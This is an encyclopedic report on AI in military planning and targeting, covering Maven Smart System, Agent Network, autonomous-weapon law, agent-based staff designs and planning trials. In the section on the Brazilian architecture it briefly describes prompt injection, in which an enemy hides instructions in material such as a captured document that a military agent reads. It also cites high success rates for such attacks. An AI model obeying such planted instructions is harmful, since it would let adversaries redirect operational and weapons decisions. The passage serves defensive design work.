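# Autonomous AI in military planning and operations: models of integration and the limits placed on them

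## How military command works and where AI enters it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to plan operations, look for targets and, in some weapons, attack them. Commanders, governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much of this work machines should be allowed to do without a human decision. Most of their proposals would either give a machine one step of a military procedure that predates AI or reserve that step for people, so this section describes the procedure first.

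### Command and control

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over forces, together with the people, procedures and systems that carry it out. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish command, which sets the intent and starting conditions, from control, which adjusts those conditions as the situation changes. For example, a general commands by ordering a division to hold a river line until Friday, and a staff officer controls by moving guns north on Wednesday because the enemy has appeared there.

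Commanders rely on a staff of officers to gather intelligence, draft several courses of action (possible plans for reaching the objective) and compare them. The commander picks one, and the staff turns it into orders. Richard and colleagues use a framework from the command theorists Alberts and Hayes, which describes any such arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. New software can change all three even when the organisation chart stays the same.

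Armies also sort their decisions into levels. At the strategic level, political leaders and the most senior commanders decide the aims of a war and the resources they will commit to it. At the operational level, a commander arranges movements and battles into a campaign. At the tactical level, units fight those battles. For example, a government's decision to stop rocket fire on a border town is strategic, a two-week plan to destroy the enemy's launchers and ammunition depots is operational, and a strike on one launcher is tactical.

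AI can enter at every level of command. Richard and colleagues describe five hypothetical scenarios, in which software maintains a shared map for a group of warships, drafts campaign plans, passes guidance between levels of command, connects the systems of allied countries, and proposes new tasks for units. The software does not fire a weapon in any of them.

### One target, from detection to damage assessment

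The targeting cycle, also called the kill chain, is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the US version in six phases. The commander first states objectives and priorities. The staff develops and ranks targets, then matches weapons to them. The commander approves the list and assigns forces. Units then plan and carry out the strikes, and analysts assess what the strikes achieved.

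How long targeting takes depends on the target. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) distinguishes deliberate targeting, which is planned days or weeks ahead, from dynamic targeting, which is done within hours against targets that turn up too late for the plan. A bridge is normally a deliberate target, while a rocket launcher on a truck is often a dynamic one. The Joint Chiefs list six quicker steps for dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

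In an invented case, an army wants to stop rocket fire on a town, and its commander has put truck-mounted launchers at the top of the priority list. A surveillance drone films a long truck under netting at the edge of an orchard, and an analyst notices it. This is the *find* step, and the truck is only a candidate target so far. The analyst can pass it on for urgent action, leave it to the planners for another day, keep watching, or discard it. If it turns out to be something the law protects, it goes on the no-strike list.

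To *fix* the target, the staff turn more sensors on it. They want to confirm that the truck is a launcher and not just carrying drainage pipes, locate it precisely enough for a weapon, and estimate how long it will stay. An infrared camera shows that the engine is warm. Radar data trace last night's rockets to the same orchard.

Then the truck drives off, and the drone's operator has to *track* it. She loses it under a motorway bridge for four minutes. When a track is lost, the staff usually go back to the fix step, because somebody must establish that the truck coming out is the same one.

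Officers decide whether to strike during the step that the Joint Chiefs call *target*. The truck has stopped beside a farmhouse. Officers check that striking it would fit the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). They look for friendly troops and protected sites nearby, choose a weapon, and estimate the collateral damage, or harm to civilians and their property. The Joint Chiefs do not allow a numerical process or a casualty estimate alone to settle the matter, and if the expected harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president. In this case, the approving officer turns down a strike at the farmhouse but approves one twenty minutes later, when the truck pulls into an empty quarry.

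To *engage*, the headquarters sends the order to an artillery battery, whose crew must receive and understand it. Observers keep checking the scene for any reason to stop, such as the arrival of a van full of quarry workers. To *assess* the strike, the staff start with drone footage of a crater and a burning truck, which establishes little more than whether the shell hit and roughly what it damaged. Analysts later judge whether the launcher is beyond repair, whether the strike hurt anyone else, and whether to strike again.

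These steps sometimes involve fewer people. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can complete all six, with what the Joint Chiefs call a "much abbreviated" process of coordination and approval. Armies were shortening the cycle well before the current generation of AI.

### Three kinds of system

People arguing about military AI often conflate decision-support systems, AI agents and autonomous weapon systems. The launcher example helps to distinguish them.

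A decision-support system analyses information and proposes options but does not use force. The US military's Maven Smart System is the best-known example. If a drone filmed a truck, such a system could compare the footage with stored images, mark the truck as a probable launcher, place it third on a list of forty possible targets and recommend artillery over aircraft. The people using the system would then decide whether to attack the truck.

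An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that uses tools and memory to pursue a goal over several steps without instructions for each one. An agent told to find the launchers shelling the town might send a second drone to the orchard, search the radio intercepts, assign a copy of itself to model escape routes, retrieve a note from the previous night's shift about a similar truck, and draft the strike request. The US Department of War (the Department of Defense until September 2025, and still commonly called "the Pentagon") launched a programme of this kind, Agent Network, in June 2026. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

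Richard and colleagues point out that whoever chooses which sources to consult also determines what information the commander has to reason with, so an agent that picks its own sources gains a share in the decision, often without anyone having decided to give it one. For example, an agent might query radar and radio intercepts but leave out the civil-affairs files, where an officer has noted that a farmer in the valley is expecting a load of pipes. The commander would still sign the order, but she would be relying on information the agent had selected.

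An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The crew might use a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, against the launcher. They would load a profile of the launcher, send the munition over the valley and wait. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes an existing weapon of this kind, Israel's Harpy, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar goes silent. None of this requires the kind of AI model that agents run on.

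The three terms overlap because "agent" describes how software works, while the other two describe what people let it do. Agent Network, as announced, is agent software in a decision-support role. The same software would be part of an autonomous weapon system if it were connected to a weapon and allowed to choose targets.

Governments have spent years debating where that last category begins. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed a working description by consensus on 4 September 2026, and its chair presented it at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, he explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished between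 a specific group of targets and a class of targets. In the launcher example, a weapon falls outside the description if officers have themselves picked out the group it attacks, such as three launchers parked together in the quarry. It falls inside if they have named only a class, such as rocket launchers in this valley, and the weapon works out which objects belong to it. States have not settled what to do about weapons that fall inside the description. The review conference in November 2026 produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to US and Russian opposition.

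### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers use three phrases to describe the human role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A warship's crew can run its defensive guns this way because an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time.

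People tend to apply these labels to whole systems, which causes confusion because one system performs many tasks. The army in the example might film the whole valley and use software to sort four thousand images an hour. The software discards all but thirty, ranks those and shows the list to an officer, who approves or refuses each strike. She is in the loop for firing but out of it for finding and ranking, because she never sees the discarded images and the ranking determines what she looks at first. She has a chance to notice if the software has mistaken a lorry for a launcher, but she cannot know that children were climbing on the lorry if the software discarded the only image that showed them. An army could truthfully state that a human approves every strike even if it had handed most of the selection to a machine.

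Policy debates involve two broader, competing standards for human involvement. Many states and campaigners call for meaningful human control, under which people understand, direct and answer for each use of force. The US standard, set out in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not prescribe a single form of involvement.

### The legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan or decide on an attack.

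The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, so someone must judge whether a truck is a rocket launcher or a load of pipes. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Someone must therefore weigh the harm to a family in a farmhouse against the rockets the launcher would fire, with no common unit for comparing them. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, so someone must judge what is feasible at that moment, such as whether the army has time to watch for another twenty minutes.

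Verification is the duty that autonomous weapons complicate most. Sari's Lieber Institute essay divides it into four tasks: gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, decide the object's legal status, and confirm that the particular object about to be hit fits. An officer who picks the target herself can finish all four before anyone fires. If the weapon selects its own target, she can decide in advance that launchers are lawful targets and how closely an object must match, but she cannot confirm that a launcher nobody has found yet fits. The weapon has to do that after launch. Sari concludes that the law must allow machines to carry out some of these assessments, while the duties themselves stay with people. By his account, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of this law, holds that people cannot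 delegate legal determinations to a machine process and must therefore satisfy themselves at activation that every possible resulting strike will be lawful.

Sari's argument about timing is the stronger one, because nobody can inspect a truck in advance. But that does not show that a weapon can inspect it well enough, and he accepts as widely agreed that current systems cannot make the value-laden judgments that proportionality requires.

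### Time against checks

Each human check in the cycle takes time, but removing one also removes a chance to catch an error. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each check takes four minutes and catches half of the wrong identifications that reach it. Of a hundred wrong identifications, fifty would get past one check, twenty-five past two, and twelve or thirteen past three. But three checks take twelve minutes. If launchers tend to move after ten, an army that insists on the third check will lose many of them, and some of those will fire on the town again.

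This calculation overstates the value of the checks, because it assumes that the officers err independently. Three officers who see the same label on the same truck on the same screen may well make the same mistake, in which case the second and third checks add eight minutes and catch very little. The safety of a strike therefore depends less on how many people approve it than on whether any of them has information the others lack.

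Commanders faced this choice long before AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell them to balance the danger of a fleeting target against the risk of hitting civilians or their own troops, and expect the balance to vary. A commander in a major war may accept more risk to civilians to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly, while a limited operation may call for slower and more detailed coordination. Their main advice for saving time is to make as many decisions as possible beforehand. An autonomous weapon takes this advice to its limit, since people make all their decisions before launch. Sari thinks that bringing a person back into the decision just before the strike would be "operationally self-defeating". That is plausible for a radar that may switch off within seconds, much less plausible for a truck that will sit in a quarry for half an hour, and not at all plausible for a bridge.

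There are four positions on this trade-off. The first is that AI should prepare options and commanders should make the decisions. The second is that AI agents should do much of the planning staff's work, with officers directing them and checking the result. The third is that machines should be allowed to act by themselves within limits on place, time and type of target that people set in advance. The fourth is that binding rules should fix what machines may decide. The ICRC's *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026), for example, recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targeting objects that are military by their nature.

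## AI prepares options and commanders decide

The US military's official position is that software should find, combine and rank information about possible targets, while a person makes every decision to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, stated this position in a video on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the American war against Iran. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said, according to DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site.

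Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, bases this division of labour on what machines and people each do well. In an onstage interview reported in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, he assigns machines the "very fast processing of data" and leaves people to analyse the situation and judge context and law. He says that humans and machines both make mistakes when working alone, and he expects them to make fewer as a team.

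Supporters of this view also argue that the old way of working left little room for judgment. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's main AI programme, says his colleagues used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. His remark appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If he is even roughly right, software that collects the data could give officers more time to think.

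### How Maven Smart System works

Cukor's programme, Project Maven, began in 2017 because US drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days searching the feeds for small signs of a threat. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir became the main industry partner. Stanley says software that could spot objects in video was not enough, because analysts still had to work across eight disconnected screens and many PowerPoint slides. Maven Smart System combines this work on one screen.

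CSIS gives the fullest public account of the steps, which the rocket launcher in the orchard can illustrate. The system starts by collecting data. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Analysts now see this material on a shared map, whereas they once had to compare some of it on printouts from terminals in different places.

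Computer-vision models, programs that recognise objects in images, search the video and satellite pictures. When a model detects a possible target, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. In the launcher case, the box would appear around the long truck under the netting.

An analyst then checks the label. She might bring up radar data for the same spot and confirm that the truck is a launcher, or see drainage pipes and reject the label. Her check establishes what the object is, but not whether the army may lawfully attack it or should do so. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers narrowing the candidates to lawful targets, ranking them, and then assigning a weapon. The software sends each request up the chain of command for approval.

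To help the user choose a weapon, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or artillery units. The user can compare how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it has.

Once an officer approves the strike, the software sends the order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that the Army's version can pass the target's details and the order to fire directly to the system that controls the artillery, but only "upon human approval". Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which saves time and removes a common source of error. Users then watch the result through the same feeds and store the damage assessment in the same system.

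Palantir later added large language models, the kind of AI that chatbots run on. In November 2024 it announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's model, Claude, onto classified networks. Claude was supplying Maven's language functions when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026 over restrictions on its use. These functions let users ask questions in ordinary language, analyse documents they upload and build assistants for particular tasks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections over time.

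Work of this kind is harder to check. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath it in a few seconds. But if a language model concludes from three weeks of detections that the enemy is about to move its launchers north, she would have to go through much of the same evidence to check that conclusion.

### Agent Network and the AI Acceleration Strategy

According to CSIS, Maven's language tools mostly respond to a user's request. The Department of War designed Agent Network, which it launched in June 2026, to work without waiting for one. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says that the agents scan continuously and will give commanders options "within seconds". The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project. Palantir provides the underlying command software, and a newer company,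 Lumbra, provides software for coordinating the agents.

The officials also state a limit: "Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets." Commanders, they say, "remain in charge of every decision".

Five months earlier, the Pentagon had described the project in broader terms. In a strategy issued on 9 January, usually called the AI Acceleration Strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). He named seven "pace-setting projects" to lead the change. One of them, Agent Network, was to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

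The other six projects range from combat to office work. Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with AI, including drone swarms, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. Project Grant is about deterrence, but Hegseth's description of it, "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", doesn't make clear what it involves. Enterprise Agents is a playbook for building agents that do administrative work.

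GenAI.mil, the remaining project, gives commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. According to Stanley, it had 1.2 million users by May 2026, and the department had deployed more than 60,000 agents through it. He also reports that it had trained more than 30,000 people, about one for every forty users.

The January wording and the June limit can both be accurate. The kill chain includes tasks besides choosing and striking a target, such as tracking it or passing on an approved order, and agents could do those while officers make the decisions. But the limit rules out less than it seems to, because it allows an agent to pick one truck out of four thousand images, propose a strike on it and send the order as soon as an officer agrees.

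It is also only a product description in a press release. Hegseth set no such limit in the strategy, where he called moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The department could later give the agents more authority without departing from the strategy. Supervising the agents may be difficult in any case. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a Pentagon intelligence-security official who does not work on Agent Network acknowledged that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

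### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In them, soldiers practise the targeting cycle, first in simulations and later with live fire at practice targets. The corps first tried Maven in August 2020, without much success, but had made it central to its targeting by 2022.

Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell. CSET carried out the analysis with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Army leaders now hope that units using Maven can make 1,000 decisions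 an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss.

Even a tenfold saving in staff would matter, but the hundredfold figure comes from comparing an exercise with a war. The staff in 2003 faced an enemy who could hide and shoot back, in places where civilians lived. Probasco's paper is mainly about how the army and its suppliers built the system. It is based on interviews and a visit to one exercise, and it gives no error rate for either cell.

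She does report that soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and that operators switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This is encouraging evidence that people can catch a machine's errors, but these soldiers had unusual advantages. They had helped develop the system and could ask its engineers to fix it.

### The targeting figures from Iran

The numbers were much larger in the war in Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced on 2 March that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven but gives no earlier figure for comparison. Caine, quoted in IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*, credited "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against those targets.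 The first-day total therefore reflects how many targets planners had prepared, and how many aircraft and missiles they had ready, at least as much as how quickly software can find new targets.

The pace on the second day fits that reading. Central Command counted just over 1,250 targets after 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, so the second day added only about 250. Cooper gave a total of more than 5,500 on 11 March, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 11,000 by 28 March. Stanley puts the total for the 38-day campaign at more than 13,000. Taken at face value, these rounded totals imply that US forces struck about 425 targets a day between the second day and 11 March, about 320 a day until 28 March, and about 220 a day after that.

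*Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) reports more than 13,500 strikes, rather than targets. The totals are close but not interchangeable, because forces may strike one target several times.

Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform "enabled" the strikes. He did not say how many of the targets the software had found, how many it had only displayed, or how many of them planners would have struck without it. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war, but disclosed that daily use had peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Staff clearly used the tools a great deal, but the amount of use is weak evidence of how much the tools helped them.

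### Seconds, hours and days

Officials also quote several time savings, which do not all refer to the same thing. Cooper said in March, just after talking about sifting through data, that AI tools could turn "processes" that once took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. Stanley made a broader claim to Congress, that Maven and the data platform had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds". But in the same statement he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours". Synchronising presumably means getting headquarters and units to work from one plan. If that still takes hours, a strike that depends on it cannot go from start to finish in seconds.

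Aircraft add a further delay. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that US doctrine allows 72 hours to plan a day's air missions, because planners must match each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a qualified crew and often tankers and escorts. Commanders keep only a few aircraft ready for targets that turn up late. The two researchers propose an AI system to shorten the planning but say it does not exist yet. Until it does, software that finds a launcher in ten seconds may save little time if the next free aircraft is two days away. The speed is more useful when an artillery battery already has the launcher in range.

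Officials have quoted these figures, which do not measure accuracy, without saying how often Maven mislabelled objects, how often analysts caught the mistakes, or how many civilians the strikes killed. On the first day of the war, a US strike killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. Breaking Defense, which gives that account, does not attribute the error to Maven and notes that armies made such mistakes before AI.

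Faster processing would not by itself prevent such an error, since software can pass on an old record as quickly as a new one. It might help if an analyst used the time saved to compare the record with recent satellite pictures. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that AI could reduce or increase civilian harm, depending largely on how well leaders ensure the quality of the system and of human oversight.

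### Adoption

Adoption has not slowed despite the lack of public evidence on accuracy. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget, by the end of September. Some of the growth may be uneven. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director in fresh push* (2026) cites sources who said the department had disclosed very little to show that the system was moving beyond fragmented deployments.

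Allies are buying similar tools. In March 2025, NATO completed its purchase of a version of Maven for use in Allied Command Operations, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. That September, the British government announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military decision-making and targeting, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years.

### Choosing what the commander sees

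Critics object that a system has already shaped a commander's decision if it chooses what she sees. In the valley example, the software discarded all but thirty of four thousand images.

Supporters can fairly reply that commanders have never seen everything. CSIS points out that US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. A person or a machine has to discard most of the material, and an exhausted analyst in the fifteenth hour of a shift can also miss the children on the lorry.

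But software filters differently from a staff. Analysts overlook different things, so one may notice what another has missed. A vision model trained on pictures of European winters might fail to recognise tanks throughout a desert, and every headquarters using it would then make the same mistake. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that models can also assign high confidence to wrong answers. They worry that officers will check less themselves if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything", a form of automation bias.

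Agent Network adds to the problem because its agents also influence when a commander must decide and which options she has in front of her. Suppose an agent alerts her to the launcher, offers three ways to strike it and estimates that it will leave in ten minutes. She can refuse all three, but she is less likely to choose a fourth course, such as moving people in the town into shelters and tracking the launcher, if nobody has worked it out for her.

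The Pentagon overstates the human role when it says that commanders are in charge of "every decision", because discarding 3,970 images is also a decision. An army could reduce the problem without going back to printouts and unwatched video. Analysts could regularly examine a random sample of what the software has discarded, and commanders could have at least one source of information that does not pass through it. Both measures would use some of the time and staff that Maven is supposed to save.

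## AI agents do the work of the planning staff

Officers can use a tool like Maven without reorganising their headquarters, but some officers and researchers think the inherited staff system is too large and too slow. They would give most of its planning work to AI agents and have a smaller group of officers direct the agents and check their work.

### The case for a smaller staff

Benjamin Jensen, a scholar of military strategy and a reserve officer in the US Army, argues for this model in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*. He thinks Napoleon would recognise a modern staff. Armies have added people to it as war spread to the air, space and information networks, and the larger staff needs more coordination. A sprawling headquarters is also an easy target for artillery, missiles and drones. Jensen's example is the "Graveyard of Command Posts"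 in Ukraine, where Russian headquarters stayed in one place and were hit.

Under his proposal, agents would combine intelligence reports, draft plans and keep the staff's running estimates up to date. Officers would spend the time saved on "what if" questions and on how a plan is likely to unfold. He concedes that general-purpose models contain more knowledge of pop culture than of war, and that untrained users tend to rely on a model instead of thinking for themselves.

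In *Beyond Linear Planning*, the Finnish officers Liikola and Blomvall (2025) worry as much about a lack of imagination as about a lack of speed. They argue that conventional planners divide a war into phases, look for one fixed point whose loss would defeat the enemy, and then miss whatever does not fit. On 27 February 2014, Russian special forces without insignia seized the Crimean parliament, and more than two weeks later Western media were still calling them gunmen and separatists.

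Liikola and Blomvall propose planning teams of four officers and two agents, or three of each. The agents would take on different planning roles and continually suggest possible enemy moves, from the likely to the far-fetched. People would still verify information, judge whether it fits the purpose, and lead the team, because leadership requires empathy and a feel for politics and culture.

The two officers suggest that agents could have helped Ukraine's defenders recognise the Crimean operation, but did not test the idea. A model trained on what people had written before 2014 might well have had the same blind spots.

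### From mission to orders

The conventional planning process has six main steps, although armies divide and name them differently. The army in the earlier example could use it to write a two-week plan for destroying the enemy's launchers and ammunition depots.

The staff start with *mission analysis*, working out what the higher headquarters wants, which forces they have, what restrictions apply and what they do not know. An agent could read the order and the supply returns, list the tasks and point out that no radar covers the eastern valley. But an order to "stop the rockets" might mean destroying the launchers, pushing them out of range or holding out until a ceasefire, and every later step depends on which meaning is intended. An article in War on the Rocks describes mission analysis as the riskiest step to automate, and recommends that staff officers frame the problem themselves before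 using an AI tool.

Next the staff develop *courses of action*, such as striking the depots first, cutting the supply road or sending troops to take the launch sites. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), written by an Italian Army major, points out that staff usually have time to evaluate only two or three, while software can produce dozens from the same starting point. Dozens of plans are useful only if they differ in substance, not just in details such as the take-off times for the depot strike.

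In *wargaming*, the staff play through each plan move by move, with an officer acting as the enemy. An agent could also play the enemy, and a simulation could repeat the battle hundreds of times with different assumptions. The results might show that the road plan fails whenever the enemy has stockpiled more than four days of rockets.

The staff then make a *comparison*, scoring the plans for qualities such as speed, risk and simplicity. An agent can fill in the scores and test how the ranking changes when each quality is given more or less weight. Suppose the depot strike ranks first if speed counts double, but the road plan ranks first if civilian harm counts double. The ranking then depends on the weights, so the commander should choose them herself.

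She also makes the *decision*, and may pick a plan, combine two or send the staff back to work. Finally, the staff write the *orders*, with annexes on artillery, supply and communications. Writing them is slow work that suits software well. For example, an agent could notice that the artillery annex has a battery firing on Wednesday from a hill it leaves on Tuesday. Once the operation begins, the agent could keep comparing the plan with events and propose changes.

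### Three designs for a new headquarters

In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (2025), Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer had already described three designs for headquarters built around such agents, each based on the work of a sociologist or philosopher.

The Networked Staff keeps the familiar staff sections but gives each one its own agent and fewer people. The intelligence agent predicts where enemy launchers will go, and the artillery agent uses the prediction to propose targets and check the ammunition. Officers review the results. This design is the closest to current practice, but it may fail if the links between agents break.

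In the Relational Staff, clusters of agents act as complete, competing planning teams. A commander could tell one cluster to plan an area defence and another to plan an early attack, and have both plans within seconds. She needs very few people, but the approach depends on her asking good questions.

In the Adaptive Staff design, a small human team works through a planning agent. Other agents check each draft against supplies, readiness and the enemy's likely routes, and return corrections, so planning never really stops. Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer this design and report that it scored highest in every scenario.

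The scores are weak evidence because they came from language models that had helped design the staffs they rated. Jensen and Strohmeyer loaded more than 200 texts on doctrine, staff history and social theory into Donovan, a platform made by Scale AI. They then used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to help design the new staffs, list their strengths and weaknesses, and assess how each would cope with a Chinese blockade, missile campaign or landing. Officers discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten people. No headquarters used the three designs to plan anything, and Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results "only illustrative".

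The sponsors also had an interest in the subject. CSIS discloses in its summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, that the Pentagon's digital and AI office supported the study and that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI. CSIS lists Scale AI among the funders of Jensen's research group.

Jensen and Strohmeyer point out that officers learn a great deal from the work of planning, even when the plan itself soon becomes useless. Faster software may reduce that learning. A staff that has argued for two days about the supply road knows what to do when the bridge collapses, but it may not know if it received the plan in forty seconds.

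### Different access at each level of command

A Brazilian proposal deals with a narrower question, namely what each agent should be able to see and do. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, work at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology. In their design, a coordinating agent receives an officer's request, splits it into smaller tasks and passes these to specialised agents, each with a limited set of data and tools. The agents' access and freedom depend on who is using them:

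| Level | What agents can see | What agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive supply, finance and maintenance data | Search and combine the data with more freedom than at other levels, and write reports |
| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level plans | Write analyses and scenarios for generals and the defence ministry |
| Operational | Command-and-control data for a whole theatre | Connect information and propose courses of action, which the commander must approve |
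| Tactical | Sensor data from one unit or platform, potentially live | Give alerts and suggestions, while people control anything that affects a weapon |

Braga and colleagues would require a human to approve any recommendation that would affect operations or weapons. They also want agents to accept instructions only from authenticated members of the chain of command, and to log every instruction. The dangers they want to guard against include prompt injection, in which an enemy hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a captured document. They cite experiments in which attacks on groups of agents without adequate safeguards succeeded up to 100 percent of the time.

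Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype. Their design also has a gap that could let errors pass from one level to another. An administrative agent's count of the artillery shells in a depot changes nothing by itself, so it doesn't go through an approval gate. If the count is wrong, an operational agent might still base a campaign plan on it, and the commander approving the plan would have little reason to recount the shells.

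### COA-GPT and the problem of keeping score

COA-GPT was an early attempt to have a language model write the plan. Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich developed it at the US Army's research laboratory and presented it in 2024. According to Gallitelli, a planner gives the model military doctrine and a description of the mission in text and images. The model proposes a course of action within seconds, and the planner can ask for changes in ordinary language. Once the planner approves the result, the system runs it in a simulation based on the computer game StarCraft II.

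The system in this experiment scored plans by adding ten points for destroying an enemy unit or taking key terrain and deducting ten when a friendly unit was lost or retreated. It also counted casualties on each side.

Such a score can undervalue a good plan. In a hypothetical case, one plan destroys six enemy units and loses three friendly ones, for 30 points. Another takes a bridge, and the enemy, now short of supplies, withdraws without a fight. The second plan earns 10 points, although most commanders would much prefer it.

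Gallitelli compares the scoring with the body counts of the Vietnam War, when American units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors and the totals were a poor measure of the enemy's will to fight. He also finds that COA-GPT omits what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the accidents, delays and misunderstandings that make simple things hard in war. The simulation assumes that the planner knows where every unit is. The score does not include morale, leadership or civilian attitudes.

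These objections are strong against the scoring but weaker against using a language model. Human staffs also rely on force ratios and casualty estimates, which Gallitelli considers indispensable as long as nobody mistakes them for predictions. Programmers can add some friction to a simulation by randomly delaying convoys and cutting radio links. A plan that succeeds in 480 of 500 runs may then be a better choice than one that wins by a wider margin but in only 300. Gallitelli proposes a successor along these lines, which would attach probabilities and confidence estimates to its plans.

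Morale is harder to include because somebody would have to supply the chance that an exhausted battalion stops advancing, and nobody knows it. The software could still list the battalion's willingness to advance as an assumption, and a commander who had visited the troops the day before could judge whether it was sound.

COA-GPT also gave each unit a single order at the start and could not change it. It lost more friendly forces than methods that kept updating their orders. Gallitelli's successor would plan continuously. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so COA-GPT's results are weak evidence of how well a current model would plan. The scoring problem remains, because a better model can optimize for a bad score more effectively.

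### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has since compared software with people directly, in a series of two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, battle managers in the first experiment, in April 2025, worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with AI prototypes.

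DASH 2, held that summer, focused on matching weapons to targets. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools after watching human crews work. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software took about eight seconds to generate ten courses of action, while the human operators took about 16 minutes to generate three. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley, 2025) gives a much larger ratio, 30 times as many options as human-only teams, presumably because the two sources counted different things.

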